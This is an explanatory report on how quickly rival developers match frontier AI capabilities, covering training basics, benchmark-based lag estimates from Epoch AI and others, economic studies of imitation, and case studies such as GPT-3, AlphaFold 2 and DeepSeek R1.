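# How easily frontier AI capabilities are copied, and which ones stay scarce

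## What counts as copying a frontier AI capability?

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given date. A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build these models. When one company shows that a model can do something new, others often match it within months. In September 2024 the American developer OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Several rivals followed within months, some using several times less computing power for training, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

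The rivals did not have OpenAI's o1. They had built their own models that did well on similar tests, but those results did not show whether anyone could get the same work out of them. The best-known was R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, by the industry analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), goes so far as to claim that no one used R1 for economically valuable work. If that is right, R1 was a copy of o1 in its test performance but a poor one in its practical usefulness.

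### How developers make a frontier model

Today's leading models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training sets the weights automatically. The network produces an output, an algorithm measures how wrong it is, and small adjustments to the weights reduce the error. A finished model consists of a very large file of weights plus the code that runs them. Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights.

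The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes two main stages of training. In pre-training, developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task. Post-training then adapts the base model for use, partly through further training on chosen examples, such as a large set of radiological images. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards good attempts and penalises bad ones. People can do the scoring, but in mathematics and programming a machine can often do it by checking the answer or running tests on the program. A set of such tasks, together with its scoring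 procedure, is called a reinforcement learning environment.

All this takes data, skilled labour and compute, meaning chips and the computing work they do. Getting enough of these to develop a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A model on its own only turns an input into an output. Developers therefore put it inside a harness, software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. In a programming tool, the harness lets the model open files, run commands, read the error messages and try again. A product can also contain more than one model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and filters for harmful content.

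Developers let outsiders use their models in two ways. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them on their own machines, and the developer cannot recall them. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers send requests to the developer's service and receive answers.

### Same weights, same scores, same results

In the strictest sense, copying a model means obtaining its weights. The copy can do everything the original can. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough chips to run them can have a copy. Outsiders can get a copy of a closed model only if the developer shares the weights or they are leaked or stolen.

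Most discussion of copying uses the term more loosely, to mean reaching the same test scores with a different model. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The capability lag is the time between a leader first reaching a level of performance and a follower matching it. Analysts nearly always use benchmark scores to measure this lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, for example, lists an average lag for open-weight models of four months behind the closed frontier in general and six to seven months in cyber capabilities.

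How far a model appears to lag depends on the choice of tests. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) placed Kimi K3 about a month and a half behind the American frontier on one popular index and about five months behind on another. The first index gives 58 per cent of its weight to short programming jobs and tasks for AI agents, which are models that act through tools with little supervision. The second, Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into a single score and accounts for how hard each one is. Moonshot's own announcement of Kimi K3 covered 35 benchmarks, but none for long documents or for cyber or biological capabilities. A follower can match the leader on the benchmarks it publishes and still be well behind on capabilities they don't test.

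For users, the most demanding test of a copy is whether it gives the same results in practice. Two coding assistants can solve the same share of a benchmark's tasks yet take different amounts of their users' time. Each benchmark task comes with a clear description of the fault and tests that settle whether the repair works. In everyday work, the description is vague, the new code has to fit an existing project's conventions, and a colleague has to accept it. One assistant might find the right files and stop when the job is finished, while the other needs three corrections.

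Kimi K3 scored above Claude Fable 5, a closed model from the American developer Anthropic, in the tests that Cloutier and colleagues put together, but the analysts still preferred Fable for their daily work. They give two reasons. The first is that Anthropic has built better products around its model, such as the coding harness Claude Code. The second is that public benchmarks are easy to train for, because a developer can create reinforcement learning environments that closely resemble the test tasks. The preference of one firm's staff is weak evidence, but the second reason has some experimental support. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) describes a test in which coding models had to fill in a missing piece of code in Django, a popular web framework. The tuned versions beat the untuned original inside a harness that let them work step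 by step, but the largest tuned version did not beat it when the models had to write the missing code in one go.

A follower's model can also come closer to the frontier in practical results than its benchmark scores suggest. In June 2026 a United States export control directive cut off access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users moved to Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model that scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of software tasks. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) compared 297 of these developers with 8,908 others who had worked with Opus 4.8 and never with Fable 5. Hua estimated that access to Fable 5 raised the share of proposed code changes merged into a project within a week by 1.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3), an effect that could not be distinguished from zero.

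That measure had little room to vary, because more than 90 per cent of the changes were merged whichever model the developers used. In a sample of 2,019 changes, 95 per cent had been merged by their own authors. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether the two models write equally good code. But it does suggest that on much ordinary work, a follower could have noticeably lower scores without its users getting less done.

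The same weights can produce different results in different harnesses. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company Tessl, collected leaderboard entries for Claude Opus 4.6 on a benchmark of command-line tasks. The model's success rate ranged from 58.0 per cent in Anthropic's own harness, Claude Code, to 79.8 per cent in another. The entries came from separate organisations, any of which may have tuned its harness to the test. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) made a more controlled comparison on matched tasks and found that success rates differed by only 0 to 8 points, with most differences statistically indistinguishable from zero. However, some harnesses used up to 40 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, per solved task as others. Someone who obtained a leading developer's weights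 and ran them in an inefficient harness might solve nearly as many problems but pay far more for each.

### Routes to a copy

A follower has five ways to get there, and most real cases probably mix several.

- Its own researchers can rediscover the method independently, with the advantage of knowing that it works.
- They can rebuild it from published research and other public hints, as a small academic team nearly did with the protein-structure model AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release.
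- The follower can hire staff who did the original work.
- It can use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.
- It can steal the weights.

Only theft gives a follower the leader's actual model. The other routes produce a different model, which may or may not match the leader's scores. Distillation needs an existing teacher model, so it cannot directly surpass the best one available. Epoch AI thinks original research is the only way a developer with little compute might overtake the frontier, and that copying mainly helps such a developer stay close enough to try.

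Researchers disagree about how much the routes achieve together. Cloutier and colleagues argue that no method stays secret forever, and they find that in each era of AI, open models have taken about half as long to catch up as in the era before. Epoch AI accepts that copying narrows the gap but doubts that it can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, because the developer with more compute can run more experiments, train bigger models and copy the follower's inventions.

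### Commodity and scarce capabilities

A capability is a commodity when several suppliers offer it at similar quality, so that buyers choose mainly by price. It is scarce when few actors can supply it because some input is limited or withheld. Both terms describe supply at a given time, so a scarce capability can become a commodity without any change in what it does.

The AI capability needed for routine office and programming work is already close to a commodity. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) quotes Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, as saying that for many routine tasks cheaper models are fast and capable enough and can cost up to 50 times less. His estimate does not apply to the hardest work that the leading models do.

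A capability can stay scarce even after one follower copies it. If the follower keeps its model closed, buyers have two suppliers, and both may keep their prices high. If the follower publishes its weights, any company with suitable chips can offer the same model, and price competition can begin quickly. Scarcity can come from a shortage of inputs such as chips or specialised data, or from a leader's decision to keep its most powerful model for itself or for selected customers. That decision also denies followers the outputs they would need for distillation.

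### What economists learned from earlier products

In 1981 the economists Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner published what Mansfield later described as the first empirical study of imitation costs. They asked firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries about 48 new products. Rivals had already imitated 34 of them, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that legal imitation cost on average about 65 per cent of what the innovator had spent and took about 70 per cent of the time.

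Imitation costs varied widely around the averages. For about half of the products, the imitator's cost was either below 40 per cent or above 90 per cent of the innovator's. For about one product in seven, copying was no cheaper than inventing, usually because the innovator had know-how from long experience with related products and processes, and its patents did not disclose that know-how. Patents gave less protection than most people assume, as rivals imitated about 60 per cent of the patented innovations within four years of their introduction.

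These figures do not translate directly into a forecast for AI. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, measures imitation time from the start of the imitator's own research to the day its product goes on sale, but a capability lag starts when the leader succeeds. Suppose a leader needs ten months to develop a new capability and a follower needs seven. If the follower begins on the day of the leader's release, the lag is seven months. If rumours prompted it to begin three months earlier, the lag is four months, even though the work took just as long. The cost figure also includes factories, manufacturing start-up and marketing, which are needed to sell a rival product but not to achieve a benchmark score.

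*Profiting From Technological Innovation* (Teece, 1986) argues that when imitation is easy, the profits from an innovation may go to the owners of complementary assets rather than to the inventor. These are the other things a business needs to turn an invention into sales, such as manufacturing, distribution and after-sales support. Teece's standard example is the CAT scanner, which combines X-ray images into cross-sections of the body. The British firm EMI developed it and brought it to the United States in 1973. EMI had lost the market lead within six years, and by the eighth year it had left the business to later entrants.

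Teece's *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the argument, adds a distinction between codified and tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge, which people can write down, passes easily from firm to firm. Tacit knowledge is hard to transfer unless someone who has it can demonstrate it, so a firm has a reason to hire a rival's engineers even after reading all their papers.

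For an AI developer, complementary assets include the harness, the data centres that serve customers, and the customers themselves. Cloutier and colleagues describe a case from late 2025 in which the harness seems to have mattered more than the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 outscored Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on the analysts' tests, but the analysts judged that users had a better experience with Opus because Anthropic had focused on the harness. Complementary assets can protect a leader whose model others have matched, or help a follower that already has the customers and lacks only the model.

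## How far behind the leaders are the followers?

On public benchmarks, the best open-weight models usually score about what the best closed models scored three to six months earlier. On benchmarks with private questions, the lag is about eight to ten months. These figures measure how long ago the leaders scored what the followers score now. People often misread them as forecasts of when the followers will reach the leaders' present level.

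### Looking back, looking forward and counting points

The backward-looking lag is the time since the leader first scored what the follower scores now. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), a blog post by a writer on machine learning, calculates it for a series of open-weight releases. Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first had an equal or higher score to when the open model's weights became public. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, had a lag of 130 days, counted from the release of o1-preview on 12 September 2024.

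The forward-looking lag is the time a follower will need to reach today's best score. For o1-preview this also turned out to be 130 days by Raschka's measure, but nobody could have known that in September 2024. Until the follower catches up, the lag has to be forecast using assumptions about chips, staff and the pace of research.

scaling01 made such a forecast in July 2026 for Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model launched that April. If Chinese models kept to their past trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), they would reach its estimated score in March 2027. That is a forward-looking lag of 11 months, with a 90 per cent interval of about 9 to 14. Yet the backward-looking lag of Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time, was only about five months. Mythos Preview had jumped well above the closed models that K3 had just matched, and a jump by the leader does not lengthen the backward-looking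 lag at all.

The gap in points is the difference between the leader's and the follower's scores on a given day. An analyst can read it off a leaderboard, but the same gap can represent different lengths of time.

### Epoch AI's estimates

The ECI rests on item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. In the usual logistic form, the model's predicted score on the benchmark is

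score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The slope sets how sharply scores rise on either side of that point. A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the observed scores together, so a model can get an ECI without having taken every test. The units are arbitrary, and on Epoch AI's scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has an ECI of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

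In October 2025 Epoch AI compared the best closed and best open-weight scores over time. Across the scores that both had reached since January 2023, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months (90 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3), which Epoch AI reported as three months. At any given time, the best open-weight score was on average 7 points lower (0 to 14). Epoch AI counted near-ties as catching up, so DeepSeek-V2, which scored 125, matched GPT-4, which scored 126, after about 14 months. For a while in 2024 there was no gap, because Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

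The next estimate covers 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It tested significance by drawing many random resamples of the benchmark scores and recalculating the ECI for each one. It counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. The average lag was four months and the average gap was 8 points (7 to 11). When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months.

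The rise from three months to four is not good evidence that followers are falling behind. Four months is well within the confidence interval of the October estimate, and the two calculations use different methods and cover different periods.

For Chinese models, open or closed, Epoch AI found a longer average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. All the models at the frontier in that period came from the United States. The Chinese average is longer than the open-weight one partly because the leading open-weight models used to be American too. They were almost always Meta's Llama models until Chinese developers took over around 2025, according to *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026). Since then, the best open-weight model has often also been the best Chinese model.

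### A worked example: Kimi K2.6

Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6, which had an ECI of 151.60, on 20 April 2026. The table lists closed models that raised the top score around that time, with the scores Epoch AI published in May.

| Release date | Closed model | ECI | Points above Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | −1.60 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.45 | 1.85 |
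| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.19 | 2.59 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.89 | 4.29 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.63 | 5.03 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.73 | 6.13 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.35 | 7.75 |

Under the strict rule, K2.6 would have led the field until Gemini 3 Pro came out on 18 November, so its lag at release was 153 days, or about five months. The lag can be much shorter under the lenient rule. The scores are so uncertain (the interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3) that K2.6 plausibly beat Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro in at least 5 per cent of the resamples. If it did, it would count as level with the frontier until 5 February, and the lag would be 74 days.

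K2.6 was 6.13 points behind the leader on the day of its release. Three days later, the release of GPT-5.5 Pro widened the gap to 7.75 points, but the lag in time had grown by only three days.

This helps to explain why Epoch AI's two headline averages, a lag of four months and a gap of 8 ECI points, seem inconsistent. Together they seem to imply that the frontier rises by 24 points a year, but it has risen by about 15, and at that rate four months are worth only 5 points. Most of the mismatch comes from the lenient rule, which counts a near-tie as catching up when measuring the lag, while the 8 points are the full difference. The strict rule's lag of six months implies a gap of 7.5 points, close to the 8 that Epoch AI found. K2.6 fits as well, since 153 days at 15 points a year is 6.3 points.

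The rest comes from the frontier advancing in steps. The top score hardly moved between August and November 2025, then rose by about 3 points in a day. A small difference in a follower's score can decide which side of such a step it falls on. GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 149.94 on 7 April 2026, just below GPT-5. By the strict rule, it had not yet matched a model from the previous August, so its lag was eight months. K2.6 scored 1.66 points more, about 40 days of progress at the average speed, but this cut the open-weight lag by 103 days.

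To estimate the lag, scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend line to each country's scores and measure the distance between the lines. On the ECI, this put China 6.1 months behind in July 2026, whereas scaling01 got 4.4 to 5.3 months by comparing K3 with the American models just above and below it. A trend line is less affected by when individual models happen to be released, but it is also slow to show a real change of pace.

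### Tests that developers have not seen

Epoch AI warns that its figures may understate the lag because followers can tune their models to public benchmarks. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks.

By one measure, open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind closed models on public benchmarks in spring 2026, and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The lag is the number of months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to pass a given score, with scores marked off about every 5 percentage points. The estimates draw on about 110 such crossings across 17 benchmarks.

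Some of the extra lag on private tests may not be real. Several testers keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies instead of the developers' own services, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. OpenAI also had access to FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, and this access may have raised some closed models' scores.

*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's standards institute, avoids the hosting problem because the testers downloaded the model's weights and ran them on their own cloud servers. They also reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check the set-up. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released on 16 June 2026, with overall capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December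 2025. The lag was about six months overall and about four months in cyber capabilities.

Z.ai had claimed more for GLM-5.2, placing its coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were at most two months old. CAISI checked this with PortBench, its own unpublished benchmark, in which models rewrite command-line tools in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent, Opus 4.8 60.7 per cent and GPT-5.5 78.0 per cent. But on SWE-Bench Verified, a well-known public benchmark of software repairs, GLM-5.2 was less than 6 points behind GPT-5.5. Even Opus 4.6, then four months old, did significantly better than GLM-5.2 on an uncontaminated software benchmark built by CAISI.

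PortBench may be harder than SWE-Bench Verified, and harder tests can separate models that score alike on easy ones. That would not support Z.ai's claim, because easy tests can hide a lag. For example, GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 both scored above 95 per cent on all of CAISI's mathematics tests, so a lag could not be measured from those results.

Kimi K3's lag behind the leaders depends on the task, so an average over building web pages and solving mathematics problems would be wrong for both. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that K3 ranked first in July 2026 on a leaderboard where people vote on the web pages that models build. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, it solved about 39 per cent of the problems, while some American models solved close to 90 per cent.

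### Models that nobody outside has seen

Lags also depend on which models the public can see. Developers may hold back a finished model for months while they test it, or never release it. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch.

The lag between finished models is the lag between releases, plus the time the leader holds its model back, minus the time the follower does, so equal delays cancel out. Suppose the leader waits 114 days, which is Cloutier and colleagues' estimate of the time between the end of Mythos's training and the release of Fable 5, and the follower waits 30. If their releases are 120 days apart, the models were finished 204 days apart. There are no good figures for followers' delays. scaling01 thinks American developers'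 more thorough safety testing could add about a month to the gap.

Missing scores can also make followers look further behind than they are. DeepSeek released V4-Pro on 24 April 2026, but Epoch AI's May figures had no ECI for it, so the calculation excluded it. In October 2025, Epoch AI said it did not yet have enough results for two recent open-weight models that had probably narrowed the gap.

### Is the lag getting shorter?

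If Cloutier and colleagues are right, the time followers take to catch up halves with each era of language models. They divide the history into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agentic work, and measure catch-up time from the release of an era's first important closed model to the release of the first open-weight model that matches it. They use separate benchmarks for each era because old benchmarks no longer distinguish between models once scores approach the maximum. A model's composite score is the average of its benchmark results, each expressed as a percentage of the era's best result on that benchmark.

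In the early scaling era, dated from 2022 to 2024, Meta's Llama-2-70B started with a composite score of 39.9, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama-3.1-405B closed that gap in July 2024. In the reasoning era, R1 started only 12.1 points behind o1, and an updated R1 closed the gap in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview. The agentic era began with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 overtook it after 4.8 months. GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months, and CAISI also matched those two models using different tests.

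Three eras are very little evidence for a trend, and the result depends on which start dates and tests are used. Raschka says R1 matched o1-preview after 130 days (4.3 months), about half the 8.5 months that Cloutier and colleagues give for the same lag. With Raschka's figure for the reasoning era, the lag would not have halved between the reasoning and agentic eras.

By the time followers match the first model of an era, the leader has moved on. Cloutier and colleagues report that the leading developers released a model every 120 days on average in the reasoning era and every 51 days in the agentic one. The followers' lag of 8.5 months in the reasoning era therefore covers about two releases by the leaders, and their lag of 4.8 months in the agentic era covers about three. Followers have become faster in calendar time, but they have not gained on the leaders when the lag is counted in releases.

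Other evidence also suggests that the lag is not steadily narrowing. On the 17 public and private benchmarks, it was shortest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and had grown by spring 2026. Lambert, who works on open models and is one of their best-known advocates, wrote in February 2026 that the lag was holding steady at about six months, and he expected it to be six to nine months in future. He was surprised that it had not grown, given how much more compute, purchased data and user data the leading American companies have. The best reading of these figures seems to be a roughly constant but noisy lag, which would still mean that followers improve about as fast as leaders.

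### Late 2026: 93 days or nine months?

By the end of November 2026, reports of the lag seemed to contradict one another. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gave a figure of up to nine months. On 3 December, Raschka put the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind.

The nine-month figure is a projection. Tom's Hardware starts from a September estimate of three to six months by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. It argues that the lag could grow to about nine months if American companies' defences against distillation hold Chinese developers back further, with tighter rules on renting chips as an added burden. Because the figure describes a possible future lag, it does not conflict with a count of days that have already passed.

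The article also reports that on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points and K3.1 Pro scored 47, with models from OpenAI, Google and Meta in between. Fable 5.2 had just taken first place from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Part of the apparent widening of the gap, from four points in July to 18 in November, comes from a change in the test. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported that in July Moonshot's Kimi K3 had 57 points and the leader, Claude Opus 5, had 61. Artificial Analysis then changed its index, and scores from different versions are not comparable. The version that Raschka describes gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. Chinese models did slightly worse on some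 of the added benchmarks, according to Tom's Hardware.

Raschka used another scale from the same company, the Progress Index, to compare models over several years. On 3 December, Fable 5.2 had 368 points and K3.1 Pro had 337. Claude Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach 337, 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier.

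K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) overstates the lag when it says the model reached that level "within 93 days", because that count includes the 29 days between the release and Raschka's post.

Launch-day figures understate followers' average lag, because the lag is lowest on the day a new open-weight model appears and then grows by a day every day until a better one replaces it. K3.1 Pro's lag was 64 days at launch. If its successor arrives after 120 days, the average lag over that period will be 124 days, which is the original 64 plus half of the 120-day wait. Epoch AI's averages include this waiting time, but most announcements do not.

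K3.1 Pro can be three months behind Fable 5.1's level and still far below Fable 5.2. On the Progress Index, the closed frontier passed 323 points on 9 June and 337 on 1 September, and it stood at 368 on 3 December. It gained about 14 points in the first 12 weeks and up to 31 in the next 13. The backward-looking lag does not include this latest jump, which is the part of the leader's advantage that matters most to a buyer choosing a model today.

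Forecasts of how long such an advantage will last have a mixed record, even over a few months. scaling01's central estimate was that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview on 23 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval that began on 7 November. Fable 5 has almost the same ECI as the estimate for Mythos Preview, and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was above Fable 5's level on the Progress Index by 4 November. If the two indices agree, Moonshot matched Mythos Preview seven weeks before the central estimate and just before the interval began. They may well disagree, since K3 did much better on Artificial Analysis's tests than on Epoch AI's.

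## How fast does the know-how behind a breakthrough spread?

Well-equipped rivals have usually worked out the main idea behind an AI breakthrough within months, sometimes before the inventor published any details. The skill needed to make the idea work well has spread more slowly. For the best models, compute seems to have mattered more than either the idea or the skill.

### What a demonstration gives away

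When a developer shows that something works, its rivals learn that it is possible and can justify putting people and chips on a project that looked too risky before. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners achieved soon after Roger Bannister first did in 1954.

Rivals also learn roughly where to look. OpenAI kept o1's full reasoning secret, but it announced that the model had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, which was enough for rivals to rule out many other approaches.

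Suppose five approaches look equally promising, each costs $20 million to test, and only one works. A developer that tries them one by one needs three attempts on average, for $60 million. A follower that knows which one worked spends $20 million. A follower that knows only that one of the five works still spends $60 million on average, but it no longer runs the risk that all five will fail.

### GPT-3: seven months for DeepMind, 23 for Meta

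Sometimes a rival lacks only the knowledge that a method works. In May 2020 OpenAI published GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. Ben Cottier examined GPT-3 and eight similar models in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022). He concluded that Google and its sister company DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips to build such a model, but had not realised how useful it would be or how predictably language models improve with scale. Within seven months of GPT-3's publication, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, though it published nothing about it for another year.

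Cottier guesses that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have made the same discovery in about six months (90 per cent interval 1 to 18 months). If so, the papers saved the strongest rivals roughly half a year.

Less experienced developers took much longer. Meta's OPT-175B, in May 2022, was the first successful deliberate attempt to replicate GPT-3. It was about 2 per cent less accurate than GPT-3 across 14 benchmarks. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried but did not succeed. Cottier thinks the main obstacles were the cost of compute, followed by the shortage of people who had trained such large models. The table gives his estimates for GPT-3 and OPT-175B, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets.

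| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12 million (5–33) | $1.7 million (1.5–2.3) |
| Total compute cost, including trial and error | $49 million (15–130) | $6 million (4–10) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Know-how doesn't explain the whole saving. Meta used newer chips that can be up to six times as efficient as OpenAI's, which could account for most of the sevenfold fall in the cost of the final run. That run also made up about a quarter of the total cost in both projects, so by these rough figures Meta still had to do a good deal of its own trial and error.

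OpenAI had published GPT-3's hyperparameters, the settings that developers choose before training starts. Cottier estimates that having them saves a replicator only about 8 per cent of the compute. The team's experience could matter far more. He thinks a developer with about $10 million for compute could afford some failed runs and would need only about four people with two years' experience between them. With about $2 million, it would need talent and hardware that only the top three to seven AI laboratories had.

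### AlphaFold 2: most of the way from an outline

The academics who nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2 had only an outline to work from. DeepMind's system predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and in late 2020 it far outperformed its rivals in CASP14, a blind prediction contest. According to Epoch AI, the academics knew some of the network's main components, and that it compared the sequences of related proteins and went directly from them to a structure. They did not know the exact architecture, the formula that measured its errors during training, or DeepMind's other training innovations. DeepMind published these on 15 July 2021, the same day the academics published their own system, RoseTTAFold.

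RoseTTAFold scored about 80 on the contest's proteins and AlphaFold 2 scored about 90, where 100 means a perfect match with the true shape. The academics trained their network on 64 chips for four weeks, which Epoch AI estimates at 1.4 × 10²¹ arithmetic operations, about half of what DeepMind used. More compute might have closed some of the gap, but Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's method was also more efficient. The outline therefore helped the academics a great deal, and the unpublished details probably account for much of the remaining ten-point gap.

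Copying this breakthrough also took little compute. DeepSeek's R1 used nearly 3,000 times as much compute as RoseTTAFold, far more than a university group could normally get.

### Reasoning models: from o1 to R1

DeepSeek published its R1 model 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview, but it already had earlier work to build on when OpenAI made its announcement. R1 is a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model from December 2024. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025) traces most of R1's ingredients to DeepSeek's own work during 2024, and describes getting a good, cheap base model as most of the difficulty.

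The reasoning training itself is fairly simple. DeepSeek gave the model a batch of questions and had it write a group of answers to each one. A program then scored the answers. Each answer's score was compared with the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 16 of 64 answers are right, and each right answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. DeepSeek adjusted the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely, then repeated the process about 8,000 times. DeepSeek had published this algorithm before R1.

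Epoch AI estimated the compute for this phase by multiplying the number of steps by the questions per step, the answers per question and the average answer length. The result was about 2 trillion tokens and 6 × 10²³ operations, a fifth of the 3 × 10²⁴ used for V3. DeepSeek had not disclosed how many questions and answers it used per step, so Epoch AI took those numbers from the company's earlier work, and the true total could easily be half as large. Epoch AI put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $1 million, but an online summary of the project, *DeepSeek R1*, lists 147,000 chip-hours, which would cost $294,000 at $2 an hour.

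Epoch AI estimates that training R1, including its base model V3, took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, against 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The o1 figure is a guess that assumes OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and added little compute afterwards. If that is right, nearly all of the tenfold difference comes from the base models, so it is poor evidence that DeepSeek found a way to teach a model to reason with less compute.

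Other developers were quick too. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic had reimplemented reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 appeared at about the same time as R1. *Emergency Pod*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, discusses how the two models' reinforcement learning techniques differed. Several teams seem to have needed only the general direction to develop reasoning models of their own.

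Reasoning may have spread so quickly partly because it came from post-training. A follower copying a pre-training improvement has to train a new model from the start, which takes perhaps three months even if it knows exactly what to do. DeepSeek already had V3, and Epoch AI calculates that the model could have generated all the answers for the main reinforcement learning phase in seven or eight days.

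DeepSeek then published its method. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* describes four stages that alternate between training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), a researcher says that almost all reinforcement learning work on language models in 2025 might have drawn on R1 in some way. Most researchers therefore got the know-how from DeepSeek rather than from the company that made the breakthrough, which kept its own method secret.

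### How much of a lead comes from secret technique?

Case studies tend to pick out successful copies. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, took a broader sample of 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions, and its training compute. They then fitted the equation

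ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which rises by 0.79 for every tenfold increase in compute. The period term captures progress that all developers share, the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage over small developers, and the model term captures whatever remains.

Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into an equivalent increase in compute. The period effect for the latest models is 0.69, so shared progress since 2022–23 was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute. DeepSeek's developer effect was equivalent to a 2.3-fold increase, and Microsoft's to an increase of about 60-fold.

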